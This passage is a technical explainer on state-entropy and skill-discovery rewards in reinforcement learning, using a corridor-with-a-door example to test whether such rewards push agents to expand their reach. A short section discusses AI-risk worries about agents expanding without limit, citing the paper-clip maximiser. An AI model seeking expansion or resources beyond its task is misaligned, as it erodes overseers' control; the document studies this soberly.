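# State-coverage and skill-discovery rewards, and whether they train agents to expand their reach

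## What it means for a reward to make an agent spread

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, picks an action, and receives a new situation and a number, the reward. Training changes the agent's behaviour to increase its total reward. A designer normally writes the reward to represent a task, such as points in a game or metres walked by a robot. Some researchers leave out the task and reward the agent for visiting many situations evenly, or for learning several behaviours that an observer could tell apart by the situations they lead to. Whether an agent trained this way learns to expand into whatever space it can reach depends on the exact reward and on which kind of expansion one has in mind.

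### States, policies and rewards

A state is a description of the agent's situation at one moment. For a simulated robot, it might list the body's position and the angle of each joint. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a mapping from each state to a probability distribution over actions, written π(a | s). On a line of cells, for instance, a policy might assign probability 0.7 to "step right" and 0.3 to "step left" in cell 3. In most modern work, the policy is stored in a neural network, which training adjusts. Training often proceeds in episodes, in which the agent starts somewhere, acts for a number of steps, and then starts again.

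Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. The standard method is to multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, calculates that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. He also works through a line of five cells with a reward at only one end. At γ = 0, only the step that enters the rewarded cell has any value. At γ = 1, every move has the same value, because the agent can always reach the goal eventually, so the values give it no guidance. At γ = 0.9, the shortest route is the best one. The choice of γ can therefore affect whether an agent spreads. A reward fifty steps away keeps about 60% of its value at γ = 0.99 but only about half of one percent at γ = 0.9, so an agent can fail to travel because its designer set γ too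 low.

### Why researchers leave the task out

The simplest reason is that a task reward is often zero almost everywhere. Murphy calls such a reward sparse, meaning that the agent gets feedback only on the rare occasions when it happens to achieve the goal. In *Diversity is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) add that scoring behaviour can take a human's time even when simulation takes almost no resources, and that it is hard to design a reward that produces the intended behaviour. They also note that in an unfamiliar environment, it may not even be clear which tasks an agent should be able to learn.

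*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) addresses a different problem. Reinforcement learning had produced agents that mastered Go and learned Atari games from the screen, but each could do only the task it had trained on. The benchmark copies the way language and vision models learn from unlabelled data first and then adapt to particular tasks. An agent trains in a simulator for up to two million steps with no task reward. It then gets 100,000 steps with the reward of a specific task, called a downstream task, such as making a two-legged figure run or a robot arm reach for a target.

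During the long opening phase, when the task's own reward is missing, the agent needs a substitute, usually called an intrinsic reward. Many versions reward novelty. Murphy gives one for small worlds, in which the agent gets a reward of 1/√N on its Nth visit to a state, so the first visit gives 1 and the hundredth gives 0.1. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025) describes related methods that reward prediction error. The agent trains a model to predict what will happen next and gets more reward where the model is wrong. These methods have a known flaw, the noisy-TV problem, in which the agent can get stuck at a source of pure randomness because it always remains unpredictable.

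State-coverage and skill-discovery rewards are related to these. A state-coverage reward is higher when an agent spreads its visits evenly over states. Skill-discovery methods, such as the early examples VIC and DIAYN, reward an agent for behaviours that an observer can tell apart. Recent work on skill discovery includes *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026).

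### Measuring how evenly an agent spreads its visits

Describing these rewards exactly requires the state distribution, which is how often a policy visits each state, written as probabilities. *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity* (2025) explains it as the generalisation of normalised state counts, which are the visits to each state divided by the total number of visits. If an agent visits four cells 4, 2, 1 and 1 times in eight steps, its state distribution is 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8.

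Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, ask what an agent could usefully learn with no reward signal at all, and study objectives that depend on nothing except this distribution. Their version includes the discount factor:

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ · P(the agent is in state s at step t)

The factor (1 − γ) makes the probabilities add up to one. Early visits count more than late ones, but the state distribution does not otherwise depend on the order of visits, so two agents that take quite different routes can have the same distribution.

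The entropy of the visit distribution, H = −Σ d(s) log d(s), is larger when visits are spread more evenly over more states. With the natural logarithm, it is measured in nats. An agent that never leaves one state has an entropy of 0, and one that visits sixteen states equally has an entropy of log 16 = 2.77 nats. The lopsided agent on four cells has an entropy of 1.21 nats, compared with log 4 = 1.39 nats for even visits to the same four.

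Entropy depends on both how many states an agent visits and how evenly it visits them, so an agent that visits fewer states can score higher. An agent that spends half its time in one of 16 cells and divides the other half evenly among the remaining 15 has an entropy of 2.05 nats. An agent that divides its time evenly among only eight cells has an entropy of log 8 = 2.08 nats.

Entropy also does not depend on where the states lie. An agent that divides its time evenly among 16 neighbouring cells has the same entropy, 2.77 nats, as one that divides it evenly among 16 cells scattered over a city. A robot that stands still and moves its arm evenly through 16 positions has the same entropy too, if the designer included arm positions in the state. Much of what follows depends on what the designer includes in the state.

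Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In skill discovery the two things are the state and the skill label z. The label is an extra input to the policy, which the training program draws at random at the start of each episode and then leaves alone. The policy's behaviour with z held at one value is a skill. Mutual information has two equivalent forms, both of which Laskin and colleagues set out:

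I(S; Z) = H(S) − H(S | Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

Here H(S) is the entropy of the states visited across all skills, and H(S | Z) is the average entropy of the states once the label is known. H(Z) is the entropy of the label, and H(Z | S) is its average entropy once the state is known.

Suppose there are 16 cells and four equally likely labels, and each label keeps the agent in its own block of four cells, which the agent visits evenly. Together the skills cover all 16 cells evenly, so H(S) = log 16 = 2.77 nats. Within one skill the entropy is log 4 = 1.39 nats, and the difference, 1.39 nats, is the mutual information. The other form gives the same answer, because an observer has log 4 = 1.39 nats of uncertainty about the label before seeing which cell the agent is in and none afterward.

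If every skill instead visits all 16 cells equally often, the entropy of the states visited by all the skills together is still 2.77 nats, but the cell gives no information about the label, so the mutual information is zero. States can also give partial information about the label. For example, if two labels are equally likely and every state leaves three-to-one odds on which one is active, the mutual information is 0.69 − 0.56 = 0.13 nats.

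### A corridor with a door

A world of 100 cells in a line is enough to compare these rewards. The agent starts every episode in cell 1 and at each step moves one cell left, moves one cell right, or stays put. The state is just the cell number. A door separates cells 50 and 51, and only an agent that has learned to open it can reach cells 51 to 100. Those cells contain no prize or task. In Murphy's terms, the door is a bottleneck, a place that many paths from different starting states to different goals must pass through.

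Even in a world this simple, "spreading" can mean several things. Coverage is how many states the agent visits and how evenly it visits them. Reach is how far the agent gets from the start, measured in steps in the corridor. Accumulation is whether skills build on one another and help with new tasks.

Higher coverage, measured by state entropy, doesn't always mean greater reach. In a 100-cell corridor, an agent that starts at cell 1 and paces evenly over cells 1 to 16 has a state entropy of 2.77 nats but never gets more than 15 steps from the start. An agent that walks straight to cell 100 and stays there for the rest of a 1,000-step episode visits every cell and has the maximum reach of 99 steps, but its state entropy is only 0.78 nats because about 90% of its visits are to the last cell.

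Neither agent has necessarily accumulated anything. Testing for accumulation would require setting a new task, such as fetching an object from cell 80, and checking whether the earlier training speeds up learning. The training would help if the agent could use door-opening as the first stage of a longer behaviour instead of having to discover the door again. Murphy describes a method called skill chaining that is designed to reuse skills in this way. The agent learns a skill that achieves the goal, then another that brings it to states from which the first skill works, and so on backwards. But skill chaining needs an explicit goal to start from, which reward-free training does not supply.

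In URLB, Laskin and colleagues score an agent by how well it does on a downstream task after the short second phase, partly because they found it hard to measure the diversity of an agent's data in a general way. A high URLB score is evidence about accumulation, or at least the part of it that concerns new tasks, but only indirect evidence about coverage and reach. Eysenbach and colleagues note a similar gap for skills, where a slight difference in states is enough to make two skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully diverse.

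For any reward, the incentive to pass the corridor's door is the difference between the most reward an agent can get with access to all 100 cells and the most it can get when confined to cells 1 to 50. Everything else stays the same, including the number of skill labels and the length of the episode, which is long enough that the walk from cell 1 takes up only a small share of it. If the difference is positive, training can increase the reward by getting the door open, and the size of the difference indicates how strong the push is. If the difference is zero, an agent may still go through the door for some other reason, such as the random actions it takes while learning.

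Eysenbach and colleagues ran an experiment with a similar layout, in which the agent starts in a hallway and can move more freely once it reaches a large room. DIAYN learned skills that leave the hallway, which makes them distinguishable from one another. Here a skill-discovery reward did drive an agent out of its starting area, but that area was cramped. The corridor with the door has as many cells before the door as after it, so it tests whether a reward drives an agent to seek more room even when it already has enough.

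### Expansion as the aim and expansion as a means

People who study risks from AI have mostly worried about agents that expand because expansion helps with something else. Murphy retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an agent rewarded for making as many paper clips as possible. Its reward includes no limits, so its best plan could be to turn everything on Earth over to paper-clip production. The agent would have much less reason to expand if its task were to make fifty paper clips and stop. When the reward is for expansion itself, there is no finished task to remove the pressure to expand. Training on such a reward would select directly for behaviour that safety researchers would otherwise expect only as a side effect. This concern could be wrong for two reasons. The reward may stop increasing long before the agent has reached everywhere it could, and mathematics can often settle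 whether it does. A reward used in training also does not by itself determine what the finished agent goes on to do, which is much harder to settle.

So the judgement has to go in steps, because a finding at one step does not carry over to the next. A reward whose optimum does not require passing the door can still produce agents that pass it, and an agent with a wide reach can still be useless on a new task. The order is:

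1. Write down what the reward pays for, in terms of states and skill labels.
2. Work out which behaviour would earn the most, using the corridor as a check.
3. See what training finds, which may fall short of that optimum or differ from it.
4. Test the resulting skills on downstream tasks, to learn whether coverage or reach has turned into capability.
5. Restrict the skills so that they keep out of unsafe states, and measure how much of their range survives.
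6. Ask what the trained agent would do afterwards, once nobody is paying it to spread.

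## Rewarding even coverage of states

The most direct way to train an agent to spread across states is to reward it for the entropy of its state distribution d. Hazan and colleagues look for the policy that maximizes this entropy, H = −Σ d(s) log d(s). With N reachable states, H is at most log N, and an agent can reach that maximum only if the layout of its environment lets it visit all the states equally often.

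### Why a fixed reward cannot express it

An ordinary reward assigns a fixed number to each state. Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019) point out in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* that some deterministic policy is optimal for any such reward. In the corridor, that policy walks to the cell with the highest number and stays there. No fixed reward makes pacing evenly over 100 cells strictly better than every other policy.

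Entropy can still be broken down state by state, with a reward of −log d(s) for being in state s. A cell that gets 10% of the visits gives a reward of 2.30, and a cell that gets 1% gives 4.61. These rewards change whenever the policy changes, so Lee and colleagues call them a pseudo-reward and do not count maximising them as a standard reinforcement-learning problem. Once the agent covers all 100 cells evenly, every cell gives the same reward, 4.61.

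A second difficulty is that entropy is not a concave function of the policy, so averaging two policies can give lower entropy than the average of their two entropies. Hazan and colleagues prove this with a six-state example. It also happens in a long corridor where the agent starts in the middle. Averaging the action probabilities of "always step right" and "always step left" produces an agent that wanders back and forth near its starting point. Optimizing over state distributions directly makes the problem convex, because the distributions that policies can produce form a convex set and entropy is concave on it. If the world is small and its dynamics are known exactly, a standard convex solver can find the answer.

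### What the door is worth

An agent confined to cells 1 to 50 can reach an entropy of at most log 50 = 3.91 nats. With all 100 cells, the maximum is log 100 = 4.61 nats. Passing the door raises the maximum by log 2 = 0.69 nats because it doubles the number of cells the agent can visit. A door with ten cells behind it would add 0.18 nats, and one with 950 would add 3.00.

Doubling again to 200 cells adds another 0.69, as does each later doubling, but each doubling takes twice as many new cells as the last. Each extra cell therefore adds less than the one before. The second cell adds 0.69, the 51st adds 0.020 and the 1,001st adds 0.001. Covering a billion states evenly gives 20.7 nats, and covering a thousand times as many gives only 27.6.

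The gain also depends on how the agent divides its time between the two sides. If it covers each side evenly and spends 1% of its time past the door, it gains 0.056 nats. At 10% it gains 0.33, almost half the maximum, and at 50% it gains the full 0.69. Beyond that the gain shrinks, and an agent that moves to the far side for good scores 3.91, the same as one that never opened the door. So an agent scores highest by reaching new states and continuing to revisit the old ones.

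In a bounded world with N states, the incentive to reach more states ends when entropy reaches its maximum, log N. In an unbounded world, the incentive keeps weakening but never disappears. Covering states evenly also doesn't guarantee that the agent learns anything. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) constructs a three-state world in which no entropy-maximising policy examines the one unknown fact.

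### Building a mixture one policy at a time

Hazan and colleagues get round the moving reward by freezing it for one round at a time. Their algorithm, MaxEnt, keeps a growing collection of policies, each with a weight. To run this mixture, the agent draws one policy at the start of an episode, with probability equal to its weight, and follows it throughout. One round goes like this:

1. Run the current mixture and estimate its state distribution.
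2. Give each state a reward equal to the slope of the entropy, which is how fast entropy would rise if the agent visited that state slightly more often. Rare states get the highest rewards.
3. Train a new policy on this reward as if it were an ordinary, fixed one.
4. Add the new policy to the mixture with a small weight η, and shrink all the older weights by a factor of 1 − η.

The slope of −d log d is infinite at a state with no visits, so the algorithm adds a small constant σ inside the logarithm. The reward becomes −log(d(s) + σ) − d(s)/(d(s) + σ).

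Suppose the mixture already covers cells 1 to 50 evenly and σ is 0.001. Each of those cells has a reward of 2.91, and each cell past the door has a reward of 6.91. The best new policy goes through the door and might stop in cell 51. If it is added with weight 0.1, and we ignore the visits it makes on the way, cell 51 now gets 10% of all visits. Its reward falls to 1.30, the lowest in the corridor, while cells 52 to 100 stay at 6.91, so the next policy goes further. No single policy here has to explore well, because the mixture can cover the corridor evenly even if each policy just stops in one cell.

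Step 3 implicitly assumes that the training procedure can find the best policy for any reward. But the reward on cell 51 has no influence on a learner that has never opened the door. For small worlds with unknown dynamics, Hazan and colleagues address this with a procedure that treats a state as maximally rewarding until the agent has tried every action there a set number of times. Until then, the agent picks the action it has tried least in that state, so it will eventually try whatever opens the door. A neural-network agent usually has no such routine and may have to get through the door the first time by luck.

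### The guarantee and the first experiments

Given an accurate planner and accurate visit estimates, the mixture comes within ε of the maximum entropy after about (400N/ε²) · log(10 log N/ε) rounds, where N is the number of states. For 100 states and an error of 0.1 nats, that is roughly 25 million rounds, each with its own trained policy. This is a worst-case bound, and running the algorithm that long would be impractical.

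*Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) later reduced the number of episodes needed considerably by treating the problem as a game. A forecaster predicts which states and actions the agent will visit, and the agent is rewarded for visiting those the forecaster considered unlikely. The algorithm needs only one episode per round, whereas MaxEnt has to estimate a whole distribution. Halving the tolerated error multiplies the worst term in MaxEnt's bound on the number of episodes by 64, while in the fastest version of the game it multiplies the number of episodes by 4 when errors are small. These results apply to worlds with a finite number of states, and they use a slightly different version of entropy, which adds up the entropy of states and actions at each step of an episode.

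Hazan and colleagues call their experiments a proof of concept. They compared MaxEnt with an agent acting at random in three simulated systems. They divided position and speed into a 10 × 9 grid for MountainCar, in which a car must rock its way out of a valley, and used an 8 × 8 grid for a pendulum. The third system was Ant, a four-legged robot with 29 state variables. Entropy rose from round to round in all three. As the mixture grew, the Ant also reached more distinct positions in the same amount of time, over 20 runs. The agents trained on a close relative of entropy, the divergence between a uniform distribution and their own distribution over states, which can push harder towards rarely visited states.

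In one experiment that went beyond simulation, Lee and colleagues trained a three-fingered robot hand to turn a knob, with a reward for spreading evenly over all knob angles. They compared this with soft actor-critic, a common algorithm that encourages random actions but does not count states. Policies trained in simulation with the coverage reward and then run on the real hand turned the knob further in both directions than the soft actor-critic policies did. The comparison used five training runs, with p-values of 0.019 clockwise and 0.001 counter-clockwise. They also trained on the real hand for about nine hours, and the range of angles kept widening. The knob's angles form a small, closed space, but the reward did extend the agent's reach within it.

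### When there are too many states to count

The Ant experiment shows a limit of counting visits to states. Hazan and colleagues reduced the 29 state variables to seven, which were the robot's x and y position and five random combinations of the rest. They divided x and y into 16 bins each and the other five into 15 each, making about 194 million cells. They estimated visits from 100,000 steps per round, so almost every cell had a count of zero.

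Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *Behavior From the Void*, avoid counting. Their method, APT, relies on the fact that a sample from a rarely visited region has no close neighbours. A neural network called the encoder turns each state into a short list of numbers z, its representation. The training program takes a batch of past states, finds the k nearest neighbours of each in this space, and computes the reward

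r(s) = log( 1 + average of ‖z − z_j‖ⁿ over the k neighbours )

where ‖z − z_j‖ is the distance to neighbour j and n is the number of dimensions of the representation, 15 in APT. In one dimension, a state whose neighbours lie 0.1 away gets log 1.1 = 0.10, and a state whose neighbours lie 5 away gets log 6 = 1.79. Summed over the batch, these rewards approximate the entropy, up to constants, without any model of how likely each state is. An earlier method, MEPOL, used the same kind of estimate on physical quantities such as joint angles. APT made it work from camera images.

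The encoder determines what the distances measure. APT trains its encoder with contrastive learning. It makes two slightly shifted and recoloured copies of an image, then pulls their representations together and pushes them away from those of other images. This training does not account for how hard a state is to reach.

Suppose the encoder places the corridor's cells along a line, with those past the door at a tenth of the normal spacing. Going through the door then extends the line the agent can spread over from 50 to 55, which raises its maximum entropy by log(55/50) = 0.10 nats. If the encoder instead placed those cells at ten times the normal spacing, the increase would be 2.40 nats, although the corridor itself would be the same.

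Extra state variables have a similar effect. If an agent confined to 50 cells can switch a lamp on and off, and the state includes the lamp, the agent has 100 states. It can then gain 0.69 nats of entropy by using the lamp, the same amount it gains from the door. The door still adds another 0.69 nats, but the lamp is much easier to find. The robot that stands still and moves its arm gains entropy in the same way.

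This also explains an apparent disagreement about the noisy-TV problem. In a small gridworld with one unpredictable state, Lee and colleagues found that agents rewarded for prediction error were drawn to that state, while an agent rewarded for state entropy spread its visits evenly. But Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026) warn in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* that the entropy objective is poorly suited to noisy-TV problems. Both can be right, because random movement out of a single state creates no new states, while random pictures do if they are part of the state. If one cell of the corridor has a screen showing 16 random pictures, that cell becomes 16 of 115 states, and the entropy-maximising agent spends 14% of its time there instead of 1%.

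### Discounting and the long run

Hazan and colleagues maximise the entropy of the discounted state distribution. Adamczyk and colleagues argue that this is the wrong target for exploration, because a discount factor γ limits the agent's horizon to about 1/(1 − γ) steps, and an explorer should visit states beyond that horizon.

How much discounting matters depends on the size of the world. At γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps, and an agent in the corridor can still make its discounted visits perfectly even over 100 cells by moving right with well-timed pauses, so the door keeps its full value of 0.69 nats. At γ = 0.9 the horizon is ten steps, so visits past the door carry hardly any weight, and the agent can gain at most 0.014 nats from it. Discounting also limits the entropy an agent can reach in an endless corridor. At γ = 0.99 the maximum is 5.60 nats, as much as even coverage of about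 270 cells.

Adamczyk and colleagues maximise the average reward per step over an unlimited run instead, with a reward of −log d(s, a). It covers pairs of states and actions, so the agent has to use its actions evenly too. Measuring d normally takes repeated runs of the current policy, known as rollouts. Their method, EVE, does without them by using a result from linear algebra. One can write the long-run distribution as a product of two quantities, d(s, a) = u(s, a) · v(s, a), where u depends on where the agent can go next and v on how it could have got there. Eliminating v leaves a single update, which in its simplest form is

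new u = √( average of u over the next pairs ÷ sum of 1/u over the preceding pairs )

where each preceding pair counts in proportion to its probability of leading here. The program repeats this until u stops changing and reads the policy off the result. The formula includes a penalty for straying from a reference policy, so EVE makes the new policy the reference and starts again until the penalty disappears. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that the updates converge to a unique solution.

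In CliffWorld, a gridworld where stepping off a cliff returns the agent to the start, EVE came close to the maximum possible entropy over five initialisations. It reached higher entropy than MaxEnt and than rollout methods with discounts from 0.8 to 0.99, and it took fewer iterations. It also beat a rollout method that used average reward, so its advantage did not come only from removing the discount.

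The test gave EVE a complete table of what every action does in every state, so EVE only had to compute how to spread over a world that was already known. The method also assumes that actions have no random effects. In the corridor, the table would include the door from the start, so the result is little evidence of whether an agent would discover it.

An average over an unlimited run also doesn't reflect how long an agent takes to spread out. If the corridor's door is propped open, an agent that steps left, steps right or stays with equal probability will, in the long run, visit all 100 cells equally often and use all three actions equally often. It is therefore already optimal under this objective, but after 1,000 steps it is on average only about 20 cells from where it started.

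### One policy or a mixture, and how failure shows

MaxEnt returns a mixture of policies, so it has to store every policy it has trained. In principle, one policy would be enough. Hazan and colleagues cite a standard result that for any mixture, there is a single policy with the same state distribution. In each state, this policy takes each action as often as the mixture does there on average. It usually has to randomize its actions, and ordinary training on a frozen reward does not produce it.

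Keeping only the most recent policy is a mistake. That policy learned to go wherever its predecessors had rarely been, so it may explore poorly on its own. In Lee and colleagues' gridworld, without averaging over past rounds, the agent and its model of visit frequencies keep shifting between the left and right halves of the grid, each in response to the other. With averaging, the policies jointly cover the whole grid. Adamczyk and colleagues saw similar swings in their rollout baselines and had to blend successive rewards to stop them. Anyone who inspects a single checkpoint could therefore conclude that the agent has a fixed preference for one side, when a slightly later checkpoint would show the opposite.

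APT has a related problem. It computes distances to states in the replay buffer, which stores experience from all the earlier policies. Lee, Sun and Abbeel (2025), in *SEMDICE*, point out that this raises the buffer's entropy, which can be high even when the current policy covers little. They trained agents on a reward computed from the buffer in 100 random worlds with 20 states each. The buffer's entropy came close to the maximum, but the policy's own entropy did not.

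Their alternative reweights the stored data to estimate what a new policy would visit, and solves directly for the entropy-maximising distribution. In the random worlds, it converged on a single optimal policy. In MountainCar, it settled down over snapshots at 10,000, 100,000 and 200,000 steps, while APT, MEPOL and the related ProtoRL kept changing. On URLB's simulated robots, agents trained with the older entropy methods sometimes stood still. This last observation is informal, and the researchers were comparing rival methods with their own, but it fits the example of the robot that stands still.

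Coverage can also be even on average but poor in individual episodes. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) describes an agent that starts between two rooms with just enough steps to see both. A policy that depends only on the current state has to choose a room at random each time the agent is in the middle, so the agent sometimes explores the same room twice. Its visits are still perfectly even over many episodes, so the policy gets the maximum score under the usual objective.

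Suppose the agent in the corridor follows a mixture of two policies, one that paces evenly over cells 1 to 50 and one that walks through the door and paces over cells 51 to 100. The pooled entropy is close to 4.61 nats, so the mixture earns nearly all of the 0.69 for the door. But no episode covers much more than half the corridor, and in half of the episodes the agent never touches the door.

Mutti and colleagues propose instead rewarding the entropy of the states visited within each episode, averaged over episodes. The best policy for this objective needs a memory of the states it has already visited. They prove that finding this policy is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every environment.

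## Rewarding skills that can be told apart

MaxEnt's mixture can cover the corridor evenly, but a user can't direct it to a particular stretch, because the program picks one of the stored policies at random. Skill-discovery methods instead train one policy that performs a chosen skill when given its label z. The reward is the mutual information between states and labels, so it encourages the agent to open the door only if doing so can increase that information.

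*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, distinguishes the early methods by what an observer sees when guessing the label. The observer sees the final state of an episode in Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), every state the agent visits in DIAYN, and each move from one state to the next in Dynamics-Aware Discovery of Skills (DADS).

### From mutual information to a reward

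Mutual information is an average over episodes:

I(S; Z) = average of [ log p(z | s) − log p(z) ]

Here p(z) is the probability that the training program draws label z, and p(z | s) is the probability that z was active, given that the agent is in state s. The average of −log p(z) is H(Z) and the average of −log p(z | s) is H(Z | S), so the average of log p(z | s) − log p(z) is H(Z) − H(Z | S). A state contributes a positive amount when seeing it makes the active label more likely.

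Nobody knows p(z | s) exactly, because it depends on where the current policy goes under every label. The program therefore trains a discriminator, a network whose output q(z | s) estimates it. Substituting the estimate gives:

I(S; Z) = average of [ log q(z | s) − log p(z) ] + average of KL( p(z | s) ‖ q(z | s) )

The KL divergence measures how far the estimated probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when they match and never negative, so the remaining average is a lower bound on the mutual information.

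In the earlier example with three-to-one odds between two labels, a discriminator that correctly assigns them 75% and 25% gives a bound of 0.13 nats, the full mutual information. One that assigns 90% and 10% is overconfident and gives 0.04, and one that always assigns 50% to each gives 0. Training the discriminator moves the bound closer to the mutual information, and training the policy raises the mutual information itself. Both networks score higher when the label is easier to guess, which is why Eysenbach and colleagues call the process a cooperative game.

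The other form, H(S) − H(S | Z), is the average of log p(s | z) − log p(s). Replacing p(s | z) with a learned model again gives a lower bound, but the designer still needs p(s), how often the agent visits each state across all its skills. That is hard to compute in a large world, whereas p(z) can be a number the designer chose. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (Campos, Trott and colleagues, 2020) calls the version with labels the reverse form and the version with states the forward form. VIC and DIAYN use the reverse form, and DADS uses the forward form.

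### Variational Intrinsic Control

VIC builds on an older quantity called empowerment. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) defines it as the largest mutual information an agent can achieve, from a given starting state, between a sequence of K actions and the state it ends in. If actions have no random effects, this is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can end in.

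Empowerment does increase when the agent can open the door. With K = 10, an agent in cell 50 can end in 11 cells if it can't open the door, which gives an empowerment of 2.40 nats, and in 21 cells if it can, which gives 3.04 nats. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 action sequences, far more than the cells within reach, so the number of sequences doesn't limit empowerment.

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) argue in *Variational Intrinsic Control* that fixed action sequences are a poor measure of control when the world is partly random. They built a grid world where a narrow corridor leads to an open square. In the square, some cells allow only horizontal moves and others only vertical ones, and a wrong move sends the agent to a trap that it rarely escapes. Moves also sometimes fail, so an agent that follows a fixed sequence loses track of which kind of cell it is in. Measured with fixed sequences,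 empowerment in the square is low and falls as the sequences get longer, so an agent seeking empowerment would stay in the corridor. If the agent can look before each move, its empowerment grows quadratically with the skill's length, and it would prefer the centre of the square.

VIC therefore uses skills, which Gregor and colleagues call options, that react to the current state. A round of training goes like this:

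1. Draw a label z from the current distribution over labels, p(z).
2. Follow the policy with that label until the skill ends in a final state.
3. Give the agent a reward of log q(z | start, final state) − log p(z), and update the policy.
4. Update the discriminator so that it gives the true label a higher probability.
5. Change p(z) so that labels with high rewards come up more often.

The fifth step is optional. Gregor and colleagues kept p(z) uniform over 30 labels in their simplest grid world, so the maximum reward was log 30 = 3.40.

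Gregor and colleagues report two problems with this algorithm. It was hard to train with neural networks because the reward changes as the discriminator learns. It also discouraged exploration. When the agent enters a new state, the discriminator hasn't yet learned which label belongs there and will probably predict the wrong one, so the agent gets a low reward. They say the method describes the options well in a familiar region but doesn't seem to push into new regions. To get around this, they introduced a second algorithm that treats the actions themselves as the options, and the discriminator has to infer each action from the final observation.

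### Why DIAYN fixes the skill distribution

Learning p(z) makes sense for measuring control. Gregor and colleagues give an example with three skills, where the first always leads to one state and the other two always lead to another. The agent effectively has only two options, so it should pick the first skill half the time and split the other half between the duplicates.

The same adjustment can hold back learning. Suppose there are ten skills, and two visit states of their own while the other eight all visit the same states. With equal probabilities, the mutual information is 0.64 nats. The adjustment that maximises it gives each distinct skill a probability of 1/3 and each of the eight duplicates 1/24. This raises the mutual information to log 3 = 1.10 nats, although no skill has changed its behaviour. But the duplicates, which most need to change, now each run in about 4% of episodes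 instead of 10%.

Eysenbach and colleagues call this the Matthew effect. They measured it by the effective number of skills, e raised to the power H(Z), which equals the number of labels when all are equally likely and is 6 in the example above. When they started with 50 labels, learning p(z) cut the effective number by about a factor of ten. They ran the comparison on a simulated running cheetah, an inverted pendulum and the car in a valley. However, they tested a version of VIC built on their own code, and they chose p(z) with a formula instead of VIC's gradual updates. The result is therefore good evidence against learning p(z) within DIAYN but weaker evidence about VIC as its inventors ran it.

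Later work has often followed DIAYN in keeping the distribution fixed, including *IR-VIC* (2019), which builds on VIC, and Campos and colleagues' version of VIC. With N labels, mutual information can be at most log N whether or not the distribution is fixed.

### How DIAYN trains its skills

DIAYN also differs from VIC in giving a reward at every step, which provides the policy with much more feedback. Its full objective is:

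I(S; Z) + H(A | S) − I(A; Z | S)

where A is the action. The first term rewards skills that visit distinguishable states. The second rewards varied actions across all skills together. The third removes any reward for skills that differ only in their actions, because an observer can't see an action that has no effect. Eysenbach and colleagues' example is a robot arm gripping a cup, where nobody can tell how hard it grips if the cup doesn't move.

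The third term equals H(A | S) − H(A | S, Z), so H(A | S) cancels and the objective becomes:

H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z)

The last term is the entropy of each skill's own actions. The algorithm handles it through soft actor-critic, which already rewards random actions. The training loop is:

1. Draw a label z at the start of an episode, with equal probability for every label.
2. Run the policy with z as an extra input until the episode ends.
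3. For each state s that the agent visits, compute the reward log q(z | s) − log p(z).
4. Update the policy to increase this reward plus 0.1 times the entropy of its actions.
5. Update the discriminator to predict z more accurately from the visited states.

Eysenbach and colleagues chose the weight of 0.1 by experiment, to balance exploration against keeping the skills distinguishable. With a weight of zero, the method reduces to VIC with a fixed distribution over skills and a reward at every state.

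### What ten skills can earn

With ten equally likely labels, p(z) = 0.1 and −log p(z) = 2.30 for every label, so the reward at each step depends only on the probability the discriminator assigns to the true label.

| Probability given to the true label | Reward in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | −2.30 |
| 0.05 | −0.69 |
| 0.10 (chance) | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.61 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 1.00 | 2.30 |

No behaviour can earn more than 2.30 per step. In general, the maximum is log N, because H(Z) is at most log N and H(Z | S) is at least zero.

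In the corridor with the door shut, ten skills can each take their own block of five cells. If we ignore the cells they cross on the way, the discriminator can identify the skill from any cell, and the reward is 2.30. With the door open, each skill can take ten cells and the reward is still 2.30, whereas opening the door raised the state-entropy reward by 0.69.

In the forward form, an equal rise in H(S | Z) cancels those 0.69 nats. With the door shut, H(S) − H(S | Z) is log 50 − log 5 = 3.91 − 1.61 = 2.30. Opening the door raises H(S) to log 100 = 4.61 and H(S | Z) to log 10 = 2.30, so the difference stays the same. Each skill now covers twice as many cells, but the skills are exactly as easy to tell apart as before. Ten skills that each stop in a different one of cells 1 to 10 also earn 2.30, so the skills don't need to fill even the first half of the corridor.

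Counting the cells that skills cross on the way to their destinations slightly favours staying close to the start. Suppose each of ten skills walks to one cell and stays there for the rest of a 1,000-step episode. If the skills stop in cells 1 to 10, the mutual information over all visited states is 2.27 nats. If they stop in cells 10, 20 and so on up to 100, it is 2.18 nats, because their paths share more cells. VIC gives 2.30 nats in both cases because it uses only the final state.

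Campos and colleagues show that the reward also gives no incentive to visit a state just because it is new. If the discriminator spreads its probability evenly over the N labels in a state it has never seen, as they assume, the reward there is log(1/N) + log N = 0, compared with up to log N in familiar states. They get the same result for the forward form. Adding an "unknown" class that takes all the probability in new states makes the reward there minus infinity.

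So when one of the ten skills first steps into cell 51, its reward drops from 2.30 to 0. A real network might instead give cell 51 the same label as its neighbour, cell 50. The skill with that label could then go through the door without losing reward, but it still wouldn't gain any.

### What the bonus for random actions adds

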